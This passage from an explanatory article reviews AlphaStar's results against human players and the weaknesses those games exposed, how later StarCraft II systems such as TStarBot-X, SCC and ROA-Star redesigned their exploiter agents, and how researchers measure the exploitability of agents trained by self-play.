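The matchmaker looks for opponents of similar strength, so winning 60% of games is a good result at this level. But 18 wins in 30 games is a small sample, so the long-run win rate could plausibly be anywhere between 42% and 75%, and the figures for single races are even less certain. Dario Wünsch, a professional known as TLO who worked on the project, had a rating of about 6,335. Under Blizzard's rating model, the final Protoss agent would have a 46% chance of beating him, and the Zerg agent 19%.

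The opponents had agreed to the experiment but did not know when they were playing AlphaStar, so these results don't show how exploitable it would be under repeated play.

Anonymity was also hard to keep. The researchers halted a test of the midpoint agents, which had trained for 27 days, because players had recognised the accounts after 50 games. The agents' ratings were still rising at the time. According to *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019), one clue was that AlphaStar never used control groups, the keyboard shortcuts strong players use to select sets of units. DeepMind spread the final agents' games over several accounts.

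Under these conditions the final agents had no obvious weakness. Their win rates against stronger and weaker opponents followed the rating model closely, as did those of human players rated above 6,000. If many weaker players had known a trick that worked, the agents would have lost to them more often than the model would have predicted. But hardly anyone had been able to practise against AlphaStar, so few players could have known such a trick.

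### Armies that had stopped working

The best-known games outside the public server involved three professionals: TLO, the Protoss specialist Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, and Joona "Serral" Sotala, a Zerg player who won the 2018 world championship. They faced different versions of the program:

| Date | Version of AlphaStar | Opponent | AlphaStar's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | Agents from the first league, which could view the whole map at once | TLO and MaNa | 10 wins, no losses |
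| January 2019 | A prototype that had to move a camera, trained for 7 days | MaNa | 1 loss |
| November 2019 | The newest version, according to a forum account | Serral | 4 wins, 1 loss, according to forum accounts |

A column in The Escapist points out that in December the professionals often spotted a weakness but then faced a different agent in the next game. MaNa won a live exhibition game on 24 January, the only human win in eleven games according to Newcomb's *Have Hope, Humanity* (2019). The agent's army was mostly Stalkers. *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), a report on a StarCraft community site, says MaNa scouted carefully and beat it with a powerful army of Immortals. In DeepMind's own example of a strategic cycle, Immortals beat Stalkers and Void Rays beat Immortals.

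Korzekwa considers three explanations for the loss. The agent may have struggled with the camera, it may have trained too briefly, or AlphaStar's agents may have had obvious flaws all along, which MaNa had learned to exploit by the sixth game. Korzekwa favours the first two. The agent seemed worse than its predecessors at handling events on opposite sides of the map. It had also trained for only about as long as the agents that beat TLO, and those lost 94% of their training games against the agents that beat MaNa.

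DeepMind estimated the prototype's rating at over 7,000, almost as high as that of an agent without the camera restriction, which counts against this reading. Any serious handicap from the camera and the short training hardly showed in games against the league. It may have mattered more against MaNa, who raided the agent's base to distract it, because league players may seldom have done this. Korzekwa notes that nobody outside DeepMind could tell whether any league agent had learned those raids. One game can't settle the question, and the first league did not yet have the two fixed kinds of exploiter, so the loss is weak evidence about the final design.

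Players saw similar failures in later versions, however. Korzekwa watched replays from the public server in which an opponent who appeared to be AlphaStar kept using a strategy that was not working. In the BBC's *DeepMind AI achieves Grandmaster status at Starcraft 2*, Raza Sekha, one of Britain's top three professionals, recalls a game in which someone built only air units and AlphaStar "didn't adapt its play and ended up losing". He does not specify which version or race AlphaStar was playing. League exploiters were supposed to find this kind of blind spot. The weakness wasn't universal, since a picture in Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Mastered Backgammon, Chess and Go. Now It Takes On StarCraft II* shows the Protoss agent countering Zerg flying units with a strong mix of anti-air units.

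*Take That, Humans!*, a newsletter article, reports that visitors to Blizzard's convention BlizzCon queued to play against AlphaStar in November 2019. The score against Serral and the descriptions of those games come from forum posts. According to a detailed account on LessWrong, a forum where AI is a common topic, AlphaStar won three games as Protoss and one as Zerg, and lost one as Terran. In the loss, it built units suited to stopping an early Zerg attack. Serral survived into the late game and used more advanced units to destroy army after army, but AlphaStar kept building the same units until it lost. It also built the wrong units in one of the Protoss games and lost a whole army, but narrowly won with a final attack.

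Serral played without his own equipment or keyboard settings, so the 4–1 score probably overstates AlphaStar's strength. Another commenter reports that a streamer at the same event, also on unfamiliar equipment, won seven games out of ten and had largely figured out how AlphaStar played by the end. Those ten games are the closest thing in these accounts to a test under repeated play, but they are weak evidence because an equally strong player would win at least seven of ten about 17% of the time.

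Most of these losses involve late or unusual armies. The league probably covered the Photon Cannon rush better. Agents in the first league used it, and it was one of the strategies DeepMind's validation agents followed. The final agents may still have lost to some cannon rushes, but they had good opportunities to learn a defence.

### Scouting and building placement

An agent can only change its army in time if it finds out what the opponent is preparing. *AlphaStar: Impressive for RL progress, not for AGI progress*, a November 2019 LessWrong post by a long-time StarCraft viewer, argues that AlphaStar was bad at this. According to the post, the agents had a few solid plans for each race and executed them at Grandmaster level, but did not react much to what their opponents did.

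According to a commenter on the post who saw an interview with Oriol Vinyals and Wünsch, the two agreed that AlphaStar scouted less well than it did other things and that this weakened some of its strategies. AlphaStar did look for particular buildings early in the game, such as the Lair, which Zerg players need for more advanced units. The commenter had claimed that it watched only for enemy units and never for the buildings that reveal a plan, but withdrew this after seeing the interview.

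Building placement was a more visible problem. The post describes a game in which a Terran agent trapped its own units behind its factories. Terran factories can lift off and fly away, but the agent destroyed one instead and began to rebuild it before the units could get out. A commenter traced the game to a midpoint agent, so it is not evidence about the final one. Korzekwa also saw accounts that were probably AlphaStar block themselves into their own bases, and crowd their army into a dangerous bottleneck to reach a single enemy unit. Against Serral, the newest version still left gaps between its buildings, and Zerg units ran through them to kill workers.

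A single badly placed building rarely loses a game, so training gets little signal about it. The agent chooses each location from a 256 by 256 grid, and a gap in the defences may not matter until ten minutes later, when thousands of other actions have also affected the result. An exploiter could make the gap matter more by attacking through it in every game, but it would have to discover that attack first.

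The agents could win despite such mistakes because they were so good at other things. One commenter who knew StarCraft well said that AlphaStar never forgets to produce units or gets distracted, which makes up for a lot of bad decisions. Speed may even get in the way of learning strategy. In a reduced, Protoss-only experiment by Vinyals and colleagues, an agent with the normal limit on its actions per minute had an Elo of 1,540. Doubling the limit lowered this to 1,411, and removing it lowered it to 1,392. The researchers suggest that faster agents may have worked on controlling their units in battle instead of learning varied strategies.

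### What human games gave the league, and what they left out

Human games entered the league through the supervised agent, the penalty for drifting from it and the extra reward for following a strategy statistic $z$. Vinyals and colleagues tested how much each of these contributed, again in the reduced setting:

| Use of human data | Test Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, without reinforcement learning | 936 |
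| Reinforcement learning from the supervised agent | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for leaving human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with the penalty and $z$ | 1,540 |

On this scale, a bot that never acts has a rating of 0 and StarCraft's built-in "very easy" bot has 418. An agent that learned without human games was therefore much weaker than an opponent designed for beginners. Starting from the supervised agent solved that problem, but reinforcement learning then added only 84 points to the supervised agent's rating. The penalty added another 380 points, as well as stopping the agents from playing strangely. Without it, an agent can quickly lose the ability to play most human strategies while it improves at one, and may have no easy way to relearn them.

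The experiment trained agents only briefly, and an agent without human data might need much longer to get started. The choice of test opponents also favoured agents that stayed close to human play, since they included the validation agents. Still, the differences are so large that DeepMind could hardly have trained the league without human games.

The penalty for departing from human play also applied to the exploiters, so the whole league's search stayed close to human play. The penalty doesn't forbid any strategy, but a plan that needs many unusual actions is penalized for each one. An exploiter would therefore find an unusual way to win with a common human army more easily than it would find a good strategy that people rarely use.

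The choice of human games for training may help explain the loss to an all-air army. Sekha said that good players tend to play standard styles, while weaker players "often play weirdly". The supervised agent learned from players rated above 3,500, the top 22%, and its final round of training used only games won by players above 6,200. Unusual armies may have been rare in that data, in which case exploiters would rarely have tried them. Counting such armies in the replays would be a simple first check of this explanation.

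The statistic $z$ may also have discouraged agents from adapting. The system picked it at random, regardless of the opponent's plans. In games where the extra reward was active, an agent earned more for sticking to its plan even after the opponent had countered it. But that reward was often inactive, and the final agents played people without $z$, so this can only be part of the explanation.

Imitation can also preserve an action without its purpose. Forum users noticed that AlphaStar destroyed small obstacles near its base, which people do partly to avoid clicking on them by accident in a battle. AlphaStar had no such problem, but the habit did too little harm for training to remove it. In a more harmful example, a Terran agent had learned to put supply depots in front of its base and raise them as a wall when attacked. In one game the wall had a gap, and the agent raised the depots after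 the enemy had run past.

### Short searches favour early attacks

Exploiters were meant to find what the main agents had missed, but their step limit made early attacks much easier to find than strategies for longer games. A main exploiter's limit of $4\times10^9$ steps is enough for roughly five million five-minute games, but only 1.2 million twenty-minute games. An exploiter that attacks early therefore gets four times as many results to learn from, and each result depends on fewer actions.

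An exploiter learning a late-game strategy must also learn to survive until the late game. Right after a reset, the current main agents can often beat it before it has built an advanced army. Games against their past versions help, but it still has to learn to defend, run a large economy and use late units before the strategy wins games. League exploiters had a better chance of learning such strategies because they reset less often, but even for them, a rush that wins some games immediately would be easier to learn.

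### When one race stops practising

According to the LessWrong post, AlphaStar's Zerg agents suffered most from these limits. The post suggests that high-level Zerg play depends on scouting and reacting, which the agents did badly, and that they settled on early attacks that a prepared opponent can stop. As a result, the Protoss and Terran agents never had to face a strong Zerg player in the late game. The way Serral beat the Terran agent fits this explanation well.

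Only four of the league's twelve learners played Zerg, and the league had no other source of Zerg opponents. If all four favoured early attacks, agents playing the other races could not learn to beat late Zerg armies, however much they trained.

An invented example shows how this could also make scouting look useless. Suppose a Terran agent can either always prepare for an early attack, or spend some resources on scouting and prepare for whatever it sees. The first plan wins 75% of games against Zerg players who attack early and 35% against those who play for the late game. The scouting plan wins 73% and 55%.

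| Share of Zerg opponents who attack early | Win rate without scouting | Win rate with scouting |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75% | 73% |
| 95% | 73% | 72.1% |
| 50% | 55% | 64% |

If 95% of Zerg players in the league attack early and the agent meets them all equally often, training discourages scouting. But under PFSP with $p=2$, an agent that never scouts would play 26% of its PFSP games against the late-game players, because it loses to them more often, and scouting would then be worthwhile. A few strong late-game Zerg players would therefore have been enough to teach the other races to scout. PFSP can't help if the league has no such players, or if they play so badly that the agent beats them without scouting.

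The public-server results do not support the claim that AlphaStar was weaker against human Zerg players in general. The Protoss and Terran agents together won 20 of 27 games against Zerg (74%) and 23 of 33 against the other races (70%). Ratings, which account for the strength of the opponents, were higher against Zerg for one agent and lower for the other. The Protoss agent was rated 6,297 against Zerg and 6,196 against Protoss, while the Terran agent was rated 5,971 against Zerg, 5,991 against Protoss and 6,209 against Terran. These differences are small given how few games were played.

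The explanation could still be right about opponents who deliberately play for the late game. Few Zerg players on the server knew they had a reason to, and many of their games may have ended too soon for the weakness to matter. A better test would be to sort the published replays by length and by the Zerg player's army, or to have strong Zerg players aim for a late game in every game they play.

### Was the missing ingredient causal reasoning?

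Dave Churchill, an AI researcher who had reviewed the paper by Vinyals and colleagues, also counted vulnerability to strategies it hadn't seen among AlphaStar's weaknesses (Garisto, 2019). He called it the strongest StarCraft program to date but "not yet even close" to a world champion's level. The LessWrong discussion was about whether more training of the same kind could fix this vulnerability.

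The LessWrong post argues that AlphaStar lacked causal reasoning. A person can foresee that a plan would allow a certain reply, and choose a different plan before anyone has tried the reply. According to the post, AlphaStar's league could only do this through experience. Some agent had to learn the reply and start winning with it before training moved the others away from the original plan. The agents therefore had no good response to strategies that never developed in the league, and covering as many strategies as people do might take more computation than even DeepMind could afford. The post also makes the stronger claim that no known type of reinforcement-learning system could ever achieve genuine causal reasoning.

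Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, asked what the argument for this was. He replied that causal reasoning is "just another type of computation", and that training can eventually find it by making small changes to a network. He gave the example of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program that learned Go from self-play. It normally uses tree search, trying out possible moves and replies before it chooses, but its network plays at a professional level without any search, including in positions that never came up in training. Christiano saw no difference in principle that would prevent a network from doing the same in StarCraft.

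The post's author answered that AlphaGo Zero's network learned from the results of a search its designers had built in, which AlphaStar did not have. StarCraft has too many possible actions, and players see too little of the game, for the same kind of search to work. Christiano thought the search saved computation but was not essential. He guessed that training without it would take at most 100 times as much computation, and probably less than ten times as much.

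Another commenter said that search makes a program work out good answers to "cheap win" strategies, which serious players defeat easily and therefore never use against one another. Such strategies can also be missing from a league. Once its agents have learned to beat one, they stop using it, and a variation may never appear in training. A reply correctly noted that AlphaGo Zero also trained only on positions from its own games. However, its search considered many moves that it never played, and the results of that search shaped what the network learned.

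Both sides thought that training AlphaStar's kind of agent to reason well about unfamiliar strategies would be very expensive, but they disagreed about whether cost was the only obstacle or a new kind of system was necessary. Christiano thought the main questions were how large a network would have to be, and whether it could learn by copying people instead of by reinforcement learning. AlphaStar's network had 139 million adjustable weights, while Christiano guessed that existing methods would need about a trillion to a quadrillion to compete with a person.

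AlphaStar's losses don't show which view is right, because an agent may keep building the wrong army either because it cannot reason about a new strategy or because it has had too little practice. Its scouting fits Christiano's view slightly better. If the agents looked for particular buildings and changed their plans when they found them, they had learned to adapt to what they saw in at least some situations. Later researchers tried to extend this ability by changing what the agents could infer about their opponents and how the exploiters searched.

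## How did later systems redesign the exploiters?

In a single attempt, AlphaStar's exploiters had to catch up with main agents that never stopped training and find a weakness with little guidance beyond wins and losses. Teams with less computing power had trouble with both, so their redesigns mostly change where an exploiter starts and what it is rewarded for.

### Exploiters that keep earlier progress

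TStarBot-X, Tencent's 2020 program for playing Zerg, processed training data at about a thirtieth of AlphaStar's speed. Han and colleagues began by copying AlphaStar's design, using one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters. On their hardware, the exploiters either needed more than ten days per training period or stayed too weak. The league's strategies also narrowed. In several runs, the main agent settled within days on one of two early attacks, using either Zerglings (cheap, fast fighters) or Roaches (sturdier ground units).

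Lack of computing power may not be the only cause. Han and colleagues also counted the units in AlphaStar's published games against people, and found that its Zerg agent built only Roaches, Zerglings, Ravagers and Queens against other Zerg players.

Their remedy was to give exploiters better starting points. They took the supervised agent and trained six specialized versions of it on human games that featured one particular unit or strategy, such as flying Mutalisks or an immediate attack with workers. They also designed three new kinds of exploiter, all of which train against the main agent:

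| Exploiter | Where each new attempt starts |
|---|---|
| Specific | One of the six specialized supervised agents |
| Evolutionary | The past evolutionary exploiter that does best against the current main agent |
| Adaptive evolutionary | A past copy that beats the current main agent in 20–50% of games, or a supervised agent if there is none |

The adaptive rule allows an attempt to continue only from a copy that no later attempt has built on, and it favors the copy whose win rate against the main agent is closest to 50%. Suppose an exploiter's first copy wins 35% of its games against the main agent. The second attempt continues from that copy and reaches 55%. This is above the limit, so the third attempt starts again from the supervised agent and reaches 40%. Meanwhile, the main agent has improved against the second copy, which now wins 48%. The fourth attempt therefore continues from the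 second copy.

With this rule, an exploiter doesn't have to relearn everything after each reset, but it still goes back to the start when its current strategy is working well. The plain evolutionary rule doesn't send successful exploiters back. In trials, it could add several strong exploiters with similar strategies in quick succession, which caused abrupt changes in the main agent's estimates of its chances of winning. Han and colleagues left it out of their main run, where all eight exploiters used the adaptive rule and six of them started from specialized agents. Each attempt lasted between half a day and a day.

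The exploiters remained competitive with the main agent throughout the 57 days. In one-week comparisons with the copied AlphaStar design, the new exploiters used a much wider range of units. The main agents' relative population performance (RPP) also rose clearly, while that of the whole league rose only slightly. The main agents' RPP is more useful because it excludes the exploiters.

Two other changes make the final agent harder to interpret. Han and colleagues wrote six rules that pushed the main agent towards sensible reactions, such as preparing anti-air units after seeing enemy air units. They then cited the agent's varied reactions as evidence of robustness, but two of their examples follow from the rules: Hydralisks against Mutalisks, and Overseers, which detect hidden units, against burrowing Lurkers. For the last 15 days, they also added a penalty that kept each agent close to its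 own version from about twelve hours earlier. The penalty sped up learning considerably but has little to do with how exploiters search.

TStarBot-X won 35 of its 36 games against four human players, two ranked Master and two Grandmaster. The conditions favoured it because it did not have to move a camera and both Master players normally played other races. The only player to beat it, a Grandmaster, said it was poor at multitasking.

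### Exploiters that branch off from the main agent

StarCraft Commander (SCC), a Terran program from the company inspir.ai, had even less computing power per agent. Wang, Song and colleagues (2020) report in *SCC* that each agent learned from about 800 steps a second, compared with 50,000 for AlphaStar. At that speed, their longest-running main agent learned from about $4\times10^9$ steps in 58 days, as many as AlphaStar allowed a main exploiter for a single attempt.

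As SCC's league grew stronger, exploiters that started from the supervised agent took longer and longer to train. The main agent, however, could already follow many human strategies, though imperfectly. When the researchers gave it a strategy statistic $z$ and had it play a copy of itself that had none, it won between 35% and 65% of games, depending on the strategy. They therefore started new exploiters from the current main agent and rewarded them for following a chosen $z$ as well as for winning. They call this agent branching. They could choose the strategy that already did best against the main agent, to get an exploiter quickly, or one that they wanted the main agent to learn to stop.

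An example is the Reaper rush, an early Terran attack with fast units that can jump up and down cliffs. It is effective if a player executes it well, but exploiters rewarded only for winning rarely learned to do that. Exploiters guided by a suitable $z$ became much stronger at it. According to Wang and colleagues, the main agent then learned to handle the rush very well, even against people.

An exploiter that branches from the main agent also inherits its habits, so it may be slow to try anything the main agent never does, a drawback the paper does not examine. The chosen $z$ counteracts this, but only if a human game in the collection contains the right strategy. SCC's league also had three main agents instead of one. Two started from the supervised agent at different times and came to play differently, while the third branched from the oldest.

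SCC won 17 of 20 test games against four players ranked from Diamond to Grandmaster. In some games, the researchers asked the players to try risky surprise strategies, and SCC coped well. In June 2020 it beat two professional champions, TIME and TooDming, 2–0 each. But each of the four ranked players played only five games, against a main agent picked at random for each game, so they had little chance to study any one agent. SCC also had no built-in limit on its actions per minute, and the paper doesn't compare its league with one trained without branching.

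One game against TIME featured large numbers of Vikings (Terran units that can switch between flying and walking) fighting on the ground. Some people adopted this strategy afterwards, so the training had evidently produced at least one good strategy that had been rare in human games.

### Exploiters with a strategy to follow

ROA-Star, another Tencent program, combines both kinds of starting point. Huang and colleagues trained one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters to play Protoss against Protoss. In their copy of AlphaStar's league, the exploiters had gradually stopped beating the main agent, so the team gave most of the new exploiters a particular human strategy to follow instead of letting them explore freely.

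The list of strategies comes from about 121,000 human games. Grouping the games by build order and sampling from every group gave 193 values of $z$. As the main agent practises these strategies during training, the system records its win rate with each one and how far its build order departs from the target. The departure matters because a low win rate may only mean that the agent never carried out the strategy properly.

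After each reset, an exploiter becomes one of three types:

| Type | Share of resets | Starts from | Strategy to follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in AlphaStar | 20% | Supervised agent | None |
| Exploitative | 30% | Current main agent | One of the 10% with which the main agent wins most often |
| Explorative | 50% | Supervised agent | One of the 15% that the main agent follows least accurately |

The exploitative type trains to execute a working strategy better, such as by controlling units more precisely in a fight. It keeps the same strategy until its next reset, so all of its training goes into improving that one strategy. The explorative type searches for strategies that the main agent has hardly learned.

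The explorative type needed a different reward. AlphaStar's reward for following $z$ measures how similar the actual and target build orders are overall. An agent can score well by building all the common units but skipping the one unusual building the strategy depends on, such as the Dark Shrine that unlocks Dark Templars. ROA-Star's explorative exploiters instead earn a reward for each correct item only until their first mistake. An extra training term also makes them more likely to build the item they missed.

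Huang and colleagues tested this on six unusual build orders. With AlphaStar's reward, the measured success rate for the last item was 0% in all six. With the new method, exploiters that had correctly built everything before the last item went on to build it 50–80% of the time, and they reached this level within the step limit for one main exploiter.

Over the first ten days, ROA-Star's exploiters also used more varied strategies than those in the copied AlphaStar league, including "proxy" strategies, in which a player secretly builds near the opponent's base. Some exploiters in ROA-Star's league could always play the main agent evenly.

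Exploiters may have fallen behind less in DeepMind's own league. ROA-Star's main exploiters had at most $4\times10^8$ steps per attempt, a tenth of AlphaStar's limit. If the copy of AlphaStar's league had the same lower limit, as seems likely, its exploiters may have fallen behind because they had too little time to catch up. The new exploiters would still be useful to anyone with a similar training budget, but we can't tell how much they would add to a league the size of AlphaStar's.

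### Guessing what the opponent is building

ROA-Star also tries to fix the main agents' weak scouting and slow reactions. Huang and colleagues trained a separate network on human games to predict what the opponent is hiding. Its input contains only the enemy units, buildings and technologies that the player can see. It predicts how many of each unit and building the opponent has, which technologies the opponent is researching and whether key buildings stand outside the opponent's base. Every agent in the league receives a compressed summary of these predictions as an additional input. The network stays fixed during league training.

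The same network provides a reward for scouting. During training, the system knows what the opponent really has, so it can measure the prediction error. For a set of yes-or-no and multiple-choice predictions, this error is

$$H(t) = -\sum_i \log P_i(t),$$

where $P_i(t)$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer to question $i$ at time $t$. Every 30 seconds, the agent earns a reward equal to the largest drop in $H$ over that period. For example, suppose the opponent has secretly built a Dark Shrine, and the network gives this a probability of only 10%. If a scout finds the building and the probability rises to 90%, the error on that question falls from 2.3 to 0.1, so the agent gains 2.2. Sending a scout to look at something predictable earns almost nothing. The agent loses nothing if $H$ rises, because predictions naturally become harder as a game goes on.

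Agents trained this way found new enemy buildings much sooner. They also changed their own plans more, for example by building more defensive cannons, which can detect invisible units, against Dark Templars. Huang and colleagues tested two main agents, each after five days of training, against four opponents that had specialized in one strategy:

| Opponent's strategy | Win rate without opponent modelling | With it |
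|---|---|---|
| Void Ray attack | 54% | 60% |
| Dark Templars from a hidden forward base | 50% | 56% |
| Stalkers that can teleport | 22% | 52% |
| Disruptor attack | 48% | 58% |

Most of these gains are modest. The one large gain is against the only strategy that had reliably beaten the ordinary agent, which suggests that part of the agent's weakness against it came from reacting badly rather than from lacking the right units.

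### What do the worst-case win rates measure?

To see what each change contributed, Huang and colleagues trained several versions for five days each, with equal computing power. They then ran a tournament among the main agents' frozen copies and recorded the final main agents' worst results:

| Version | Lowest win rate against any main agent in the test |
|---|---|
| Copied AlphaStar design | 6% |
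| With exploiters that follow randomly chosen strategies | 12% |
| With opponent modelling | 19% |
| With exploitative and explorative exploiters | 21% |
| ROA-Star, with the new exploiters and opponent modelling | 50% |

Following any strategy seems to help, and choosing the strategy carefully helps more. The two main changes seem to work well together, since neither got beyond 21% alone. But each figure appears to come from one training run, so small differences such as 19% against 21% mean little.

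The measure also mixes robustness with general strength. If stronger agents always did better, with no cycles, every weaker agent would have its worst result against the strongest agent. The strongest agent's own worst result would be about 50%, against its latest copies. ROA-Star had the highest Elo rating of the five, so the table might look much the same even if none of the changes had repaired a specific weakness.

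The ten-day comparison in which ROA-Star's league had an RPP of 78% also included the exploiters from both leagues as opponents. ROA-Star's agent won 44% of games against its toughest opponent, compared with 1% for the copied AlphaStar agent, although its average win rate of 84% was only 14 points higher. No player from either league beat ROA-Star's agent in more than 56% of games. This is a stronger result than the five-day one because the players included specialists, but none of them had trained against the final agent after it stopped learning.

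### Sixty games against professionals

Huang and colleagues gave people a better chance to find weaknesses. After 50 days of training, the main agent played 20 games against each of three professionals, Jieshi, Cyan and MacSed, who were ranked 19th, 25th and 39th in the world among Protoss players at the time. The researchers let them use any strategy and encouraged them to look for weaknesses. Each professional played ten games in one session and ten more a week later, and could watch replays and plan during the breaks. They could choose either a flat fee of 100 yuan per game or 150 yuan for a win and 50 for a loss. Cyan took the flat fee, and the other two chose the second option.

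| Opponent | ROA-Star's wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Jieshi | 10 | 10 |
| Cyan | 12 | 8 |
| MacSed | 10 | 10 |

ROA-Star won at least three of its first five games against each player, but its win rate fell as the players learned more about it. Jieshi and MacSed both finished 10–10, so each must have won at least eight of their last 15 games. Huang and colleagues conclude that nobody found a strategy that could beat the agent consistently. This is a reasonable reading of the scores, but the overall win rate of 50% or more includes games from before the players had learned anything about the agent. With only 20 games per player, a 10–10 score is also compatible with a long-run win rate anywhere between about 27% and 73%.

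One of the professionals tried a Photon Cannon rush, a strategy that had beaten AlphaStar on the public server. ROA-Star scouted the rush in time to stop it. It also played two best-of-three matches against herO, then the second-ranked Protoss player, winning the first 2–0 and losing the second 2–1.

Huang and colleagues call ROA-Star superhuman, but its record of 32 wins and 28 losses suggests that it was about as good as these three professionals. It also played them only under the conditions it had trained for, with Protoss on both sides and a single map, Kairos Junction. AlphaStar's agents had to prepare for all three races and several maps. This difference also affects the comparison of compute. ROA-Star's main agent trained for $4.4\times10^{10}$ steps, about a quarter as many as one of AlphaStar's main agents. Both programs used four learners per race, and much of the remaining reduction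 in compute comes from training one race instead of three.

Despite these limits, the trial was a much better test of exploitability than AlphaStar's anonymous ladder games.

### Using the main agent's own judgement against it

An exploiter usually learns whether its plan worked only at the end of the game. *Minimax Exploiter*, by researchers at Ubisoft and McGill University, gives it earlier feedback by using the main agent's own estimates. The main agents in these experiments have a Q-function, which estimates how much future reward each possible action will bring. In a zero-sum game, a bad situation for the main agent is a good one for the exploiter. After each move, the exploiter therefore receives

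$$r = R - \alpha\gamma \max_a Q_{\text{main}}(s',a),$$

where $R$ is the game's ordinary reward and $s'$ is the situation after the move. The maximum is the main agent's estimate for its best available action. The factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, and $\alpha$ is a small weight. The extra term disappears when the game ends.

For example, take a game in which a win is worth 10 points, and let $\alpha$ be 0.01. If a move leaves the main agent with a best estimate of +6, the exploiter gets about −0.06. If it leaves the main agent with −2, the exploiter gets about +0.02, so the better move earns more reward immediately. In practice, the researchers shift the extra term so that it is never positive. Otherwise, an exploiter might collect extra reward by prolonging a game it was already winning.

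The main agent's estimates come from games against earlier opponents, so they may be wrong when an opponent tries something new. In StarCraft, a main agent that had never met Dark Templars might rate its position highly until they attacked. The extra term would then discourage the exploiter from preparing the attack that would win. Keeping $\alpha$ small limits this problem, because the final result still matters most.

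The experiments covered four games. In noughts and crosses and Connect Four, the new exploiter learned much faster than an ordinary one. The Connect Four opponent was a program that looked only three moves ahead, so its evaluations of positions were poor. An exploiter that relied entirely on those evaluations failed, but one that combined them with actual game results still learned faster. In the Atari game Boxing, the method worked better than rewarding only wins, but worse than simply rewarding every punch that landed.

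The largest test used one-on-one sword fights in Ubisoft's game For Honor, in a league with one main agent and one main exploiter. An exploiter counted as successful if it won 85% of its duels against a frozen main agent. In 24 hours, the new method produced 11 successful exploiters in each of three runs. Rewarding exploiters for landing or avoiding hits produced at most nine, and ordinary training produced even fewer. Over 100 hours, the new method produced 16 and ordinary training produced 13.

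The paper presents this as a gain in data efficiency, but the researchers compared results after equal training time because the extra term adds computation at every step. The new method saved a moderate amount of time over the longer run. The number of successful exploiters is also ambiguous, since a weak main agent would be easier to beat. Duels between the resulting main agents are more informative. The agent trained with the new exploiters won 80% of its duels against the one from the ordinary league, and 70% and 66% against the other two. Each agent came from its method's best run, and each pair played 1,000 duels. These results show that the agent was stronger against those three rivals, but not that it was hard to exploit.

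### Leagues outside StarCraft

*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* lists TStarBot-X, SCC and ROA-Star as the improvements on AlphaStar's league training. Projects in other games have mostly simplified it. In *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (2023), the league has a single exploiter, which resets every generation and plays only the newest main agent. *Strategy Masking* (2025) describes a small league for the bluffing card game Coup, where agents start from random networks. Every 50,000 games, the system saves a copy of the main agent and trains a main exploiter for another 50,000. Each exploiter has fixed opponents because the agents train in turns instead of all at once.

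Other projects add opponents from outside the league. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) trains a poker agent against a league, its own past versions and a set of deliberately flawed players. These hand-made players are meant to teach the agent to take advantage of mistakes, which is nearly the opposite of an exploiter's purpose in AlphaStar.

*Alpha-Kitten* (2026) shows why outside opponents may also make an agent more robust. It trained agents for a card game with several mixtures of opponents and compared 20 of them. One training recipe reserved a minimum share of games for fixed opponents that were not copies of the agent. Its agents finished near the bottom of a playoff among the 20, but did best against all four outside opponents: a random player, a program with hand-written rules and two language models. They also beat agents from an otherwise identical recipe without the minimum share in all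 four comparisons. A league's own rankings can therefore be almost the reverse of how well its agents handle unfamiliar play, although none of the outside opponents had trained to exploit the agents.

*Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026) contrasts self-play, which searches for the most robust player it can find, with its own method, which searches for all the different ways to beat an opponent. AlphaStar's league does some of both, but an exploiter still adds only one network to it at the end of each attempt. The idea of training exploiters has also spread beyond games. In *GPT-Red* (2026), a language model learns to attack other models while training alongside a varied group of defenders. These defenders become more robust than those that face only fixed attackers.

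Some recent programs have faced the same people far more often than ROA-Star did. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent for a simpler online strategy game in which players also see only part of the map. The agent won 946 of its 1,147 rated games. It won 189 games and lost 67 against Mithraaaa, whom the game's community considers its best player ever. A person who had found a reliable exploit should have won more of those 256 games.

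### Where StarCraft programs stand now

ROA-Star's matches still seem to be the most thorough published test against StarCraft II professionals. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) still uses AlphaStar as its main StarCraft example. Training such agents remains expensive, and much current work is smaller in scale. *Two-Bridge* (2026) offers short StarCraft II tasks that combine moving and fighting and run on consumer hardware. Agents trained on them from scratch, without human games, had low win rates in most versions after ten million steps.

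Another approach is to have a language model write a program that plays the game. *Compiled Agency* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) gave coding agents a description of StarCraft II, an interface and an empty file. The agents ran their own experiments and wrote programs that play without further help from a language model. Against the strongest built-in opponent, which cheats, three programs by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won 16, 5 and 12 of 16 games on unseen maps and starting conditions. Programs by Anthropic's older Claude Fable 5 won none.

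This is impressive for programs written from scratch in a single session, but it does not show that they can compete with AlphaStar. SCC's final agent had beaten the same kind of cheating opponent in at least 96% of games, and Huang and Xiao did not test their programs against people. Their results also depended heavily on which opponent the programs were developed against. The best program developed against the strongest built-in opponent won 59 of 60 games across all ten difficulty levels. None of those developed against a weaker opponent, called Elite, won more than one of six games against a much harder level.

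This approach is still weak in the original game, StarCraft: Brood War. In *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2*, McPheeters (2026) gave language models one hour to write a program that plays Protoss. GPT-6 Astra wrote the best programs, but they won only 7% of their games against three of the strongest human-written ones. In *Brood War Bench*, Swerdlow had language models play the game directly, and none got beyond beginner level. Some lost because they stopped to think as if the game were turn-based.

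The one-hour time limit makes the 7% hard to compare with programs that people have developed for years. But among the language models in that test, the best predictor of a model's score was the number of practice games it had played against the seven strongest available opponents.

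## Can a new exploiter still beat an agent trained this way?

The direct way to find out is to freeze the finished agent, train a new opponent against it alone, and measure what Timbers and colleagues call approximate exploitability. This gives only a lower bound on how exploitable the agent is, so almost any agent can look safe if the new opponent is poorly trained.

### How the test can miss a weakness

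Timbers and colleagues built their exploiter from a neural network and a tree search. The search takes the opponent's replies from the frozen agent's network, so it plans against that agent instead of a generic strong player. They first tested it in seven small games where a computer can work out the perfect reply. Against reasonably good players, the exploiter won about 95% or more of what a perfect opponent would have won.

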